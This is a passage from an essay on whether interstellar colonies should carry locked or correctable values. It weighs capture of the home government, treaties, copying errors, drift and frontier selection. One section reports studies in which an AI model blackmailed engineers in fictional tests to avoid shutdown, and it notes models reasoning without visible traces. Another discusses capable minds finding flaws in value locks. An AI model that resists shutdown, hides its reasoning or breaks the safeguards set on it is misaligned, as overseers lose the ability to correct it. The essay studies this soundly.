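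Meanwhile the real people on Earth may reach a different bargain, perhaps because of a war or an election that the copies knew nothing about. Finnveden suggested that a large coalition without time to deliberate on Earth could agree in advance to accept the result of a specified process of deliberation. The ships could then run the process. Its result would be binding by definition, whatever happened on Earth afterwards, so people there would have no corrections to send. The colonies would still have to trust the people who specified the process, and the copies would include nobody born after the launch.

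## The case for locked values

A correctable colony is only as safe as the transmitter at home, which was Christiano's main worry about Finnveden's scheme for ships that obey signed instructions. As an argument for locking values at launch, the worry has four steps:

1. Over a long enough time, somebody may seize home, or home may go wrong by itself.
2. Correctable colonies would then obey bad instructions.
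3. One bad sender would misdirect all of them.
4. Locked colonies would be spared.

### How home could go bad

Christiano distinguished between home being compromised and home going off the rails. In the first case, an enemy steals the keys or storms the government. In the second, the people in charge keep their posts but come to want terrible things. Better guards and more keyholders make theft harder, but they are useless if all the keyholders sincerely believe in the terrible order they are signing.

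He found compromise more worrying because it can happen abroad as well as at home. A lock can't protect a colony from attackers who are already there, but a colony with an open channel also has to fear attackers at home.

Some cases fall between legitimate correction and seizure of control. Christiano noted that persuasion can be part of honest deliberation or a way of competing for power. A faction that wins a majority with careful lies has taken control without breaking into any system.

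Home might also go wrong because it is safe from competition. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who discussed these questions with Christiano, wondered whether people reason as well as they do only because competition punishes those who don't. Without that pressure, he suggested, societies may backslide or drift, and nobody knows how to prevent it. Christiano called competition an important sanity check on deliberation, though he still favoured separating the two. A home with a thousand obedient colonies and no rivals would face very little of this pressure.

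All of this becomes more likely over time, but not certain. If somebody has a one in 10,000 chance of seizing home each year, the chance that it happens is about 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000. If the yearly chance starts at one in 1,000 but halves every century, the chance that it ever happens is only about 13%. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill gives reasons to expect such a fall. Advanced technology would let rulers foresee most upheavals and prevent rebellions, and a government sure of ten years in power could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

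A usurper could do the same. So the danger may be greatest in the first few centuries, when corrections from home are also most useful, and a home that falls then might never recover.

### Valid orders from the wrong people

A signature proves that somebody used the key, but not whether that person stole it, inherited it, or signed under threat.

England changed its official religion twice in the 1550s. MacAskill recounts that Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and that a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Suppose the Protestant government of Edward VI, who reigned before Mary, had launched a correctable seed. Edward had tried to keep Mary off the throne, so by his standards her reign was a capture, but her orders and Elizabeth's would both have carried the real royal seal. His colony would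 therefore have persecuted Protestants for about five years and Catholics after that.

Colonies on Earth have stayed loyal to their home country after someone captured it. Philip II of Spain claimed the empty throne of Portugal in 1580 and sent an army to enforce the claim. Most of Portugal's colonies in Brazil, Africa and Asia then accepted him without a fight, although part of the Azores held out until 1583. The Dutch, who were at war with Spain, began attacking Portuguese colonies too. In 1640 the Portuguese put their own king back on the throne, and nearly all the colonies followed him out of the same habit of obedience. Philip hadn't locked them against a later change of ruler, but someone with an interstellar colony's codes could do that.

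Colonies in space can't outrun a bad order, and a later warning can't overtake it, but loyalists at home could send a warning first. If the guards at the transmitter had six hours before the faction broke in, they could send an alarm telling every colony to ignore home's keys from then on. It would arrive six hours before the faction's order at any distance. But the alarm is also dangerous, because a faction that got hold of it could send its own new values and then the alarm, and the colonies would ignore any later correction from the lawful government.

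Distance would protect colonies that had no duty to obey. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), which explains the reasoning behind a search for the waste heat of alien industry, argues that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not bring colonies under his control if light takes longer than a lifetime to reach them. Cultures that far apart would develop separately. A correctable colony loses this protection. If such a ruler sent a single message to a colony 500 light-years away, the colony would carry it out centuries after his death.

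A usurper might not bother with distant colonies. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a forum post, observes that a government that wants only power and resources has no use for settlements it can't govern. A usurper who wants palaces gains nothing from a colony 500 light-years away. The danger comes from usurpers who have a cause or expect to live to see the results. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could have copied his mind into a computer and staffed the Politburo, police and army with the copies.

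The post suggests that governments might avoid founding colonies and instead send machines that only gather resources and bring them home. That would leave no colonies to misdirect, but whoever seized home would get everything the machines had gathered. The post's author concedes that a government devoted to some ideal must worry that its successors may change, and agreed with a commenter that strong locks on values would make governments less keen on direct control. Locked values therefore give a government with such worries a reason to allow colonies.

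### One sender and a thousand colonies

A simple count does not show that the third step is bad for correctable seeds, though it seems to be. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies, each with an independent 1% chance of going bad. On average ten will, and the chance that they all do is negligible. Now suppose that they all obey home, which has a 1% chance of falling into bad hands. The average number of bad colonies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none go bad and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

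Someone who only counts colonies lost should be indifferent between these. Capture is worse if losing all 1,000 colonies is more than 100 times as bad as losing ten. That could well be true, since a few hundred sound colonies could help their neighbours or carry on.

If one bad colony could ruin the rest, independent failures would be much worse. Forethought's proposal for a guardian on every craft warns that a reckless colony could set off a physical process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, if physics allows one. If 1,000 colonies each have an independent 1% chance of going bad, the chance that at least one does is 99.996%, compared with 1% if they all depend on home and fail together. But locked seeds might not fail independently, since seeds of one design share its flaws.

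### What a lock leaves exposed

A locked colony ignores a usurper's message, but he can also send a fleet. If star systems are easy to defend, the colony survives. If they aren't, the lock only forces him to invade each colony instead of sending it orders. That is still a real benefit, because in an afternoon he could send 1,000 colonies an order to disarm, while 1,000 invasions would take enormous resources.

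Attackers can also come from the next star or from inside the colony, and then a lock can do harm by shutting out help from home. Suppose engineers at home discover that a certain radio signal crashes the software of every seed they have built. They can repair a correctable colony by sending a patch. A locked colony could accept advice about its methods, but if it installs code from home without understanding it, it gives home a way to change its values. If it refuses the code, it has to find the flaw itself before an enemy does. A lock is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from a captured home than it causes by shutting out a sound one, which depends on how likely capture is.

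A lock also preserves the founders' own errors, and the founders may themselves be the captors. If the sender is a tyrant, a revolution that overthrows him and retakes the transmitter counts as a capture, because he would have rejected its leaders. The lock then prevents the new leaders from correcting his colonies' values.

This could happen quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the minimum energy needed to bring 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed is less than a minute of the Sun's output. Nothing can go much faster, so whoever moves first could begin settling space before anyone else could intercept the probes. This estimate leaves out braking and waste, but a faction wouldn't need to hold power for long. MacAskill also thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadists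 or psychopaths.

A decent founder might answer that she isn't a tyrant, so this is no reason to leave her own seeds open. It's true that a tyrant would lock his seeds whatever she did. But tyrants tend to think well of themselves too, so her confidence is weak evidence that she's different. And if she is drafting a law about seeds before anyone knows who will launch them, she has to consider how a bad founder could use permission to lock them.

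MacAskill notes that leaving values open can look morally reckless, because a fascist regime might take over one day. He adds that a fascist would feel the same about the risk of liberal democracy. Since the argument works equally well for both, it explains why people who fear their successors will want locked values, but it can't show that locked colonies will be good ones.

People who expect their successors to be wiser will find locked values less appealing. Suppose that in 2300 home orders every colony to give its machines the vote. A founder who expected moral knowledge to grow as medicine has would see the order as a correction, while one who expected values to drift would see it as a sign that home had gone wrong. The order alone wouldn't show which of them was right, so they would have to judge the arguments behind it, and a seed built to check only signatures can't do that.

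### Bargains between rivals

Locked values are useful even if nobody ever seizes control at home. Suppose two blocs agree to divide the stars between them and launch their seeds. If the first bloc's seeds are correctable, a later government can order them to take the second bloc's stars. The second bloc knows this, so it has to arm its colonies or take more stars before the order comes. If both blocs lock the border into their seeds, neither has to trust the other's future governments to respect it.

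Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that decisions made before launch could hold even after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions are partly self-enforcing. To explain why the sky looks empty, they suppose that old civilizations have settled large regions and are now dormant, waiting for the universe to cool because computing takes less energy in the cold. This plan requires very good coordination among colonies that can barely talk to each other.

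Finnveden doubts that rivals could check each other's ships, and the same problem applies to locks. A lock only helps a rival who can verify that it exists, and a secret exception is easy to hide. For example, the builders could add a rule that a certain 256-bit number cancels the treaty. Inspectors trying a billion billion numbers a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. They would instead have to read and completely understand the software, or help build the seed.

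MacAskill thinks something like this is possible in principle. Two countries could have an AI enforce a treaty for as long as they liked if each could verify that all the other's military and police machines were loyal to it. That would require researchers to understand how AIs work internally far better than they do now. Nayebi's proof that no program can vet every possible agent is less of an obstacle, because a country that wants its rival's trust can choose a design that is easy to check.

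Inspection before launch matters more in space because inspection afterwards is so unreliable. Forethought gives the example of a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to build computers that produce as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Through a telescope, Andy's computers might look the same whatever they were running. If Earl learns that Andy has cheated, the news will be more than two million years old, and Andy will have been benefiting from Earl's computers all that time.

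But the rivals need much less than fully locked values. The second bloc wants the first bloc's colonies to be unable to take its stars, and it can accept them changing their minds about nearly everything else. The blocs could even allow changes to the border, if the seeds accepted only those signed by both governments.

A bloc that locked its own seeds while its rival secretly didn't would be worse off than if neither had, so the bargain depends on those inspections. It also depends on the parties knowing what they are dividing. According to *Carving up the future*, an essay about such hasty decisions, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the non-Christian world within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, and there was no consensus that he had found a new continent. In 1750 the two crowns replaced the line with a border that mostly followed settlement, but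 seeds locked to the first treaty would still be enforcing it. A rule requiring both crowns to sign any change would have allowed the new border, but it would have failed as a safeguard between 1580 and 1640, when the kings of Spain also ruled Portugal and could have signed for both.

Christiano had a similar doubt about dividing space early. He found it hard to see how people could understand the situation well enough to settle the terms directly, and thought it more plausible that they would agree on a process of deliberation and defer to its results. Colonies locked to such a process would still need to receive its results or run the process themselves.

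### Launching several theories of value

Sandberg and colleagues also suggest a way to make locked values less dangerous. A civilization may have convincing reasons for its ultimate values and still think it could be wrong. If it has to plan its expansion early and can't renegotiate the plan later, they argue, it may be rational to make sure colonies can also act on other theories of value, especially if these are easy to accommodate.

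That last condition matters. Suppose the founders are 70% sure that only happy minds matter and 30% sure that only untouched nature does. Score each theory from 0, if its followers get nothing, to 1, if they get everything. If every colony is devoted to happy minds, the expected score is 0.7. If the founders split 1,000 colonies 700 to 300, and each theory's score rises in proportion to its share, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The split rules out total failure but lowers the expected score.

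If preserving 1% of star systems would achieve 90% of the value possible under the nature theory, the founders get 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.96 by setting aside that 1%. Hedging works well when a theory takes few resources to satisfy, or when its followers care much more about the first few systems than the last. The calculation is also valid only if the founders can score both theories on one scale, which philosophers dispute.

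The founders could hedge against one disagreement in the paper, about where value lies. If value lies in knowledge that a whole civilization shares, galaxies too distant to stay in touch add very little. If it lies in the happiness or beauty of each place, they add as much as the near ones. The founders could keep the nearby galaxies in contact and devote the far ones to local happiness, which would lose almost nothing under the theory of shared knowledge.

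Some theories can't coexist so easily. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization devoted to reducing suffering that meets one planning to maintain a great deal of it. The first would want to destroy as much of the second's resources as possible, even at the expense of its own future. Founders who sent out seeds for both views would set them against each other. The paper also extends the hedge to aliens, whose ultimate goals might be different but valid, so a colony might leave room for them.

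A civilization could also hedge with correctable seeds, but if it later became certain of one theory, it could order every colony to adopt it. Locked values protect the theories that the home civilization rejects, which is useful if it sometimes becomes certain too soon.

The founders can only hedge among theories they have thought of. People who sacrificed to a rain god might have hedged by devoting a tenth of their colonies to the sun god, but every colony would still have served a god. The founders could instead lock in a rule that leaves part of every system unused until someone has a better idea of how to use it. But the seed would then also need a rule for whose idea counts, and if home decides, anyone who captures home controls the reserve.

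## Whether a lock can hold

A correctable colony also depends on a lock, because it stays correctable only while it keeps the rule "obey valid messages". Once a colony loses that rule, home can't restore it by message. Suppose 1% of colonies lose the rule in each generation, their daughters inherit the loss, and obedient and disobedient colonies found equal numbers of daughters. After 100 generations, 37% of the newest colonies (0.99¹⁰⁰) still obey. After 1,000 generations, the number in Barlow's plan for the galaxy, only one in 23,000 does. To keep 99% of colonies obedient for 1,000 generations, the builders would have to limit the loss to one colony in 100,000 per generation.

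The same arithmetic applies to a seed locked to the goal of making factories. The correctable seed has less to protect, because its change rule and list of keys would fit on a few pages and home can repair the rest. The lowest possible loss depends on its cause.

### Worn tools

Machinery is the hardest part of a seed to copy exactly. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares a self-copying probe with a living cell. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which are partly made of protein, so a ribosome that makes mistakes produces faulty parts for later ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, the mistakes multiply until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above it, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilizes. A probe's machine tools have the same problem, because a slightly inaccurate lathe makes the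 parts for the next lathe.

Kowald illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. A probe of generation *n* works at a fraction *S* = *qⁿ* of the original's quality, and it needs *k*/(*S* − *S*min) years to copy itself, where *S*min is the quality at which copying breaks down. He lets each copy lose 5% (*q* = 0.95), sets *S*min at 10%, and chooses *k* so that the first copy takes 500 years. A generation-44 probe takes about 91,000 years to copy itself, and a generation-45 probe can't. If stars are 5 light-years apart and probes fly at 1% of light speed, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and they never get past 225 light-years.

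Kowald says builders could avoid this with tighter tolerances and more inspection, but he thinks they wouldn't bother. Inspection takes time and extra machinery, and people who live a few thousand years at most want results soon. So they would choose an accuracy that gives quick copies and failure many generations later. This is plausible for a civilization that only wants to explore its neighbourhood, but one that cares who runs a galaxy for the next billion years has a good reason to spend the extra time and machinery on accuracy.

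Kowald's probes also fail with their software intact, so a worn-out colony could have the right values and be unable to act on them. Hardware failure threatens the lock if any part of it is hardware, such as a chip that checks signatures. A badly made chip might accept every signature. Builders would want a damaged chip to reject every signature instead, but it would then reject legitimate corrections too, and a correctable colony would become a locked one.

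Wear might be useful. If seeds did stop working after 45 generations, a colony with a corrupted goal could spread it no further than that. But a colony able to build starships could presumably also improve its machine tools enough to avoid the limit.

### Damaged data

Values stored as data are much easier to copy than a lathe. Wiley points out that the memory chips in an ordinary computer leak charge, so the computer has to rewrite every bit thousands of times a second, yet it almost never loses one without detecting the loss. He also takes up Tipler's suggestion that a seed could carry a checksum, a short number calculated from all its data, and not start if a mutation had changed the data so that it no longer produced that number.

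Suppose a seed carries 10¹⁸ bits, or 125,000 terabytes, and each bit has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of coming out wrong when a colony copies it. Each copy then contains about 1,000 errors. Now suppose the seed carries five copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. A bit comes out wrong only if at least three of the five copies have it wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is 10 × (10⁻¹⁵)³ = 10⁻⁴⁴. Over 10¹⁸ bits, this gives 10⁻²⁶ errors per replication, or 10⁻¹¹ errors in 10¹⁵ replications, enough replications to put a colony at every star in 10,000 galaxies like ours. At the storage density of DNA, the five copies would weigh a hundredth of a gram.

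Most of the 1,000 errors would do no harm. A code of values a million words long takes up about 50 million bits, so even without voting, only one copy in 20 million would contain an error.

The calculation makes two assumptions that a real seed could violate. The first is that votes happen often. A flight to Andromeda at 99% of light speed takes about 360,000 years on board. If the five copies sat untouched for that long and 1% of the bits in each decayed, about 10¹³ bits would be wrong after the vote. The seed would have to wake up now and then to compare its copies and rewrite the damaged parts, or use a stronger code than simple voting.

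It also assumes that the copies fail independently, but shared faults are a far bigger threat than random errors. If a bug in the copying software changed all five copies in the same way once in every billion replications, 10¹⁵ replications would produce a million altered seeds, and voting among the copies would catch none of them.

*Survival Strategies* (David Eubanks, 2008) works out what this means for anything meant to last forever. (He is not the Eubanks who planned the swarm to Proxima.) In his example, an archivist adds one hard drive every year and replaces any that fail, so there are *n* copies of the data in year *n*. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever, because the chance that every drive fails in the same year shrinks so fast. But if there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, that something destroys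 all the drives together, the data will eventually be lost no matter how many copies there are. The builders of a lock would have to make the shared risks keep falling.

Wiley worries less about mutations, and compares them with cancer. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while the cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison because one probe would contain a large number of cell-like parts, as well as complex software. They still agree that the risk of mutation wouldn't stop every civilization from building such probes. Their simulation doesn't test this risk, since it assumes that no probe ever makes a copying mistake. The comparison is also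 weak because a corrupted colony can go on founding others, whereas a cancer usually dies with its patient.

Wiley adds that an intelligent probe should notice when one of its offspring is badly abnormal. But a parent whose own values had changed would see nothing wrong with offspring that shared the change, and might scrap a healthy one. It would be safer for each new seed to compare itself with a master copy of its values that home signed before the first launch. Colonies could check the signature but not forge a new one.

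### Words that outlast their world

Copying a rule perfectly preserves its words but doesn't stop the world from changing around it. The United States Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and the wording hasn't changed. The Congress that proposed the ban also passed a law that let courts have thieves publicly whipped, a punishment most American judges would now find cruel.

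A colony would face stranger cases. Suppose its founders locked in "never kill a human being", and by 3200 the colony runs thousands of copied human minds on its computers, some identical and some merged. The founders may never have considered whether it is killing to delete one of ten identical copies, or to pause a mind for a century with no plan to restart it. The colony has to choose a reading, and if it also has a strong goal of building factories, that goal will push it toward the reading that frees the most computers. It could do something that would horrify the founders even though its values had not changed.

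Rules about physical quantities hold their meaning better. "Use no more than 1% of the star's light" would be as clear in a million years as it is now. But such rules are easy to get around, since the colony could leave the starlight alone and take the star's planets apart for fusion fuel. Values like kindness are also hard to express as physical quantities.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that once machines can think as well as people, an institution could store its values as whole minds as well as texts. A mind can answer questions that a text doesn't cover. Error-corrected storage would keep the original exact, and the institution could reset any running mind that began to drift to the stored version. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue nearly any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

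Resetting a judge, like restoring a stored copy of the founders' minds, limits drift to the time between resets, so a judge reset every week has only a week to change. This makes a colony very unlike any human society, where each generation has to teach its values to the next and never does so exactly.

The colony still needs a memory, and drift can happen there instead. Suppose each week's judge reads the rulings of earlier ones. The first forbids drilling within a kilometre of living microbes. A later judge, seeing that no harm has come from drilling at that distance, allows it at 900 metres, and another allows it at 800. After a few dozen reasonable decisions, the colony is drilling into the microbes, even though every judge was an exact copy of the one the founders chose. The builders could let the judges see facts but no past rulings, though this would make decisions somewhat inconsistent.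 They could also put each question to 1,000 fresh copies, brief each one differently, and let the colony act only if nearly all of them agreed.

Even this would preserve any flaws in the original. For example, a judge copied from a priest of the rain god would approve of the sacrifices every week for a million years.

### Minds that can open the lock

A colony can't reset everybody, because an engineer who forgets everything each week will never finish a starship. It would probably reset its judges and let its workers learn. The workers would eventually become far more capable than the judges meant to restrain them. If they think a million times as fast as human brains, 1,000 years would give them the equivalent of a billion years to look for a flaw in a lock that people designed in 2200.

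Omohundro's argument about goals implies that minds that share the locked values won't want to remove them, just as a chess robot won't take up checkers. The lock is then safe, but it is hardly needed. If the minds want something else, the lock has to withstand opponents who are cleverer than its designers. So a lock's strength depends mostly on whether the colony can keep producing minds that don't want to break it. This is the problem of obedient successors that Soares and colleagues ran into.

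Eubanks argues that a mind can't even be sure of its own future behaviour. He imagines a robot whose deepest rule, Rule Zero, is "never do anything that ends your existence". The rule outranks all others, but the robot is intelligent enough to find it and can rewrite its own code. It may need to rewrite that code, because its original programming won't fit every situation. People, for example, fall asleep at the wheel despite a strong instinct to survive, and would be wise to edit the part of the brain responsible if they could. But to be certain that its edits will never lead it to drop Rule Zero, the robot would have to simulate every future version of itself in every environment, which would take a mind more complex than its own. Eubanks connects this with a theorem of Alan Turing's, which sets the same kind of limit as Nayebi's proof: no single method can tell, for every self-modifying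 robot, whether it will eventually destroy itself.

A particular robot could still restrict itself to changes it can prove safe, and Eubanks himself quotes a software researcher who hoped to build tools that would settle 99.9% of such questions for programs people actually write. If such a tool gives no verdict on the remaining one upgrade in 1,000, the colony can refuse that upgrade and lose a little efficiency. If it wrongly approves one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one bad upgrade gets through in the first 1,000.

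Engineers are still far from being able to give an AI values that would last through such upgrades. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons cut it to 3%, but training on near-copies of the test didn't improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Teaching it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test and better in the audits, and the effects of training on documents about the character Anthropic wanted survived a further round of training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given the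 same standard training can adopt different values if they have earlier read different documents about how they should behave. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of one such set of documents tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and that documents about good and bad AIs led to much the same behaviour in realistic tests. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He added that one of the newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes its motives harder to check. A seed run by an AI like these could pass every test before launch and still behave differently at its destination.

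The builders could instead forbid the colony to create any mind stronger than the lock can handle. That might work for a colony with no neighbours, but one with ambitious neighbours would be limiting its engineers' intelligence while its neighbours' engineers improved.

### Adapting without drifting

Weak minds are only one way a lock can leave a colony unable to cope. Eubanks asks how adaptable a self-copying probe should be. A probe that can alter its own construction may give rise to an ecology of mutants, some of which could return and compete with their makers. If its designers somehow remove the tendency to mutate, it won't adapt to conditions they didn't expect. He suggests there may be no "sweet spot" between the two, which could be one reason nobody has filled the galaxy with probes.

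He explains the value of variety with a game in which a creature gains a year of life each time it acts on a safe turn and dies if it acts on a deadly one. Odd-numbered turns appear to be safe, and every creature that acts on them does well until turn 999, which is deadly. In a varied population, some creatures happen not to act on that turn, and their descendants carry on. A thousand identical colonies would all act on turn 999 and die. Life on Earth has lasted so long partly because its survival hasn't depended on preserving any particular creature, whereas a lock is meant to preserve something particular.

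The builders can escape much of this dilemma by giving colonies the same locked values but different methods. One colony might mine moons, another live off comets and a third stay deep underground. A bad year for mining would then leave the other two unharmed. Planners can vary methods separately from goals, but natural selection can't, because a creature's genes settle both what it seeks and how it seeks it.

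In present AI systems, too, values aren't cleanly separated from knowledge and skills. All three are spread through billions of numbers that training adjusts together. A colony could use voting to preserve those numbers exactly, but then its minds would never learn anything permanent. If it trained them further to deal with a new kind of comet, it might change their values as well. Locked values would be much safer in a mind whose builders knew which part held them, but nobody yet knows how to build a capable mind like that.

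A colony can't survive every danger by changing only its methods. Omohundro describes a defeated agent that would give up some of its goals to survive, but a locked colony facing a much stronger neighbour has to refuse and die. The founders might well prefer that, since a colony converted to the neighbour's goal would be no use to them. As a result, though, the colonies left after a few million years may be mostly ones whose locks failed.

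### Selection at the frontier

Even a rare failure can matter if it helps the affected colonies spread. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) uses economic theory to ask which behaviour would dominate the edge of an expanding civilization. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony can act independently, and that whoever reaches an empty star system first keeps it. Under these assumptions, if the expansion goes on long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those who travel at the highest sustainable average speed, whatever anyone originally wanted. They spend enormous resources on speed. At the very edge, each colony grows fast and launches a great many seeds, of which on average only one founds another colony.

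A perfect lock would remove the variation in values that Hanson assumes. If every descendant of home has the same values, selection can act on values only where those descendants meet rivals from elsewhere. Selection multiplies the colonies whose locks have already broken in a way that makes them spread faster, but it doesn't break the locks.

How fast seeds without good values would multiply relative to the rest depends on how much those values slow a seed down, and simply carrying them would slow it hardly at all. Any seed needs star maps, blueprints and software. If a list of values made up a billionth of this data, and the data made up a thousandth of the seed's mass, the list would add a trillionth to its weight. Even if that slowed the seed by a trillionth, it would be less than four light-days behind after 10 billion light-years.

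The advantage of a faster lineage is easy to calculate if space is uniform, speeds are constant and the first to arrive keeps each system. Suppose one lineage spreads at *s* times the speed of the rest. By travelling diagonally it can stay level with the frontier and still have a sideways speed of √(*s*² − 1) times the frontier's. While the frontier grows from radius *r*₀ to radius *r*₁, the lineage spreads on every side through an angle

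φ = √(*s*² − 1) · ln(*r*₁/*r*₀),

and it ends up holding (1 − cos φ)/2 of the frontier. The table gives the result for a fault that appears when the frontier is 10 million light-years from home and has until 10 billion light-years to spread.

| Speed advantage of the faulty lineage | Share of the frontier it ends up with |
|---|---|
| 10% | All of it |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| One part in a million | 0.002% |
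| One part in a trillion | One part in 42 billion |

A lineage with an advantage of a trillionth would take over the whole frontier only after the frontier had grown by a factor with nearly a million digits. Hanson's argument concerns the very long run, and the expansion of the universe stops the competition long before that. An early fault does more damage: if one appeared 10 light-years from home, an advantage of 1% would be enough to take almost everything, although home would also have its best chance of catching the fault.

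Seeds with good values could also copy whatever their greedier rivals do, then pursue their own goals once they have claimed their territory. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the problem in a 2025 talk, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an essay by Christiano. A civilization that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips can expand in the same way, because both need galaxies and neither cares what the expansion looks like. The two civilizations could even agree to slow down.

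Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail against "locusts", which want only to expand and consume. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which a civilization that wanted to do anything else with the galaxy would not do. Such a civilization couldn't make a deal with them either, because they have no use for a galaxy except to burn it. With a 1% advantage, one such lineage would take about a fifth of the frontier (second row of the table), and several would take more.

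Good values can also slow a lineage's spread through the behaviour they require, which matters far more than their weight. Suppose seeds make 10-light-year hops at a tenth of light speed and spend 500 years building at each stop, and the founders make each colony wait 20 years for advice before it starts. A lineage that drops the wait takes 600 years per hop instead of 620, so it spreads about 3% faster. In a flat disc like our galaxy's, with home at the centre, a lineage that first dropped the wait 1,000 light-years out would hold about a third of the frontier by 50,000 light-years. Selection would have removed the pause that let home correct a colony in time, while leaving the founders' ideas about happiness and microbes unchanged.

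A faulty lineage behind the frontier could attack its neighbours. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on healthy ones. Wiley replies that the predators could never catch prey that is always moving outward at full speed. But he also grants, as Nicholson and Forgan point out, that probes which stay behind in explored regions would be exposed. Colonies stay behind by definition, so their safety depends on whether a star system is easier to defend than to attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated on that basis that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value.

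The speed of light limits how strongly selection can favor faster-spreading lineages. If the original seeds average half the speed of light, counting stops, a faulty lineage could spread almost twice as fast and would soon occupy the whole frontier. If they average 99%, no lineage can spread more than about 1% faster. Founders who fear being outrun by their descendants would therefore want very fast seeds and short stops. Home would then have only days or weeks after launch to send a correction that could catch a seed bound for a nearby star.

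## When an open channel is worth its risk

Founders who knew how to build a perfect lock would still have to decide whether to use it. They could start by estimating what each design loses on average. Let *p* be the chance that the values a seed carries at launch are seriously wrong, and *r* the chance that a good correction reaches the colony in time if they are. Let *c* be the chance that somebody captures home while the update channel is open. The founders lose *L*w if a colony keeps seriously wrong values, and *L*c if it obeys a usurper. An open channel then saves *p*·*r*·*L*w on average and costs *c*·*L*c, so it is worth having when

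*p*·*r*·*L*w > *c*·*L*c.

Suppose the founders think there is a 30% chance that their values are seriously wrong and a 50% chance that a correction would arrive in time. An open channel would rescue the colony in 15% of cases. If capture is as bad as an error at launch, they should leave the channel open if the chance of capture is below 15%. If capture is three times as bad, the limit is 5%.

These limits are a little too strict because they are based on the full loss from a capture, even when the colony's values were already wrong and less could be lost. Correcting for that raises them to about 17.6% and 5.3%. The difference hardly matters because nobody can measure any of the inputs.

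*p* is the least reliable input, because the founders have to judge their own values. The people who sacrificed to a rain god would have put it near zero and locked their seeds. A founder who puts it at 5% should accept no more than a 2.5% chance of capture. A founder who notices how many past societies were sure of values that now look terrible might put it at 90%, and could accept a 45% chance.

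### A closing date

The founders can also design a seed to accept corrections for a fixed number of years after launch and then lock its values. Most of the errors that people at home ever find will probably turn up fairly early, but the danger of capture lasts as long as the channel stays open.

Suppose that if the launch values contain a serious error, home has a constant yearly chance *k* of finding it and sending a correction, and that somebody has a constant yearly chance *h* of capturing home for good. After *T* years, the chance that home has found the error is 1 − e⁻ᵏᵀ, and the chance of a capture is 1 − e⁻ʰᵀ. Compared with a lock at launch, a channel that closes after *T* years gains

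*p*·*L*w·(1 − e⁻ᵏᵀ) − *L*c·(1 − e⁻ʰᵀ).

The gain grows for as long as another open year is worth more in corrections than it costs in captures. It peaks at

*T* = ln(*k*·*p*·*L*w/(*h*·*L*c))/(*k* − *h*).

With *k* at 1% a year, *h* at one in 10,000 a year, *p* at 30% and equal losses, the best closing date is ln(30)/0.0099, or about 344 years after launch. By then home has a 97% chance of having found any serious error, and the chance of capture is 3.4%. Keeping the channel open forever would be much worse than having none, because any constant yearly chance of capture eventually makes capture certain. The founders would be accepting a certain loss to avoid a 30% chance of an equal one.

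| Change to the example | Best closing date (years after launch) | Date after which the channel does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 344 | 3,570 |
| Capture is three times as bad | 233 | 1,050 |
| Capture is ten times as likely each year | 122 | 343 |
| Home finds errors ten times more slowly | 1,221 | 3,430 |
| The chance of wrong values is 5% | 163 | 510 |
| Capture is 30 times as likely each year | Lock at launch | Launch |

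The founders don't need to get the date exactly right, because closing the channel at half or twice the best date loses only about a tenth of the gain. The decision to open it at all matters much more. They should open it only if *k*·*p*·*L*w is greater than *h*·*L*c, which in the example means the yearly chance of capture has to be below 0.3%.

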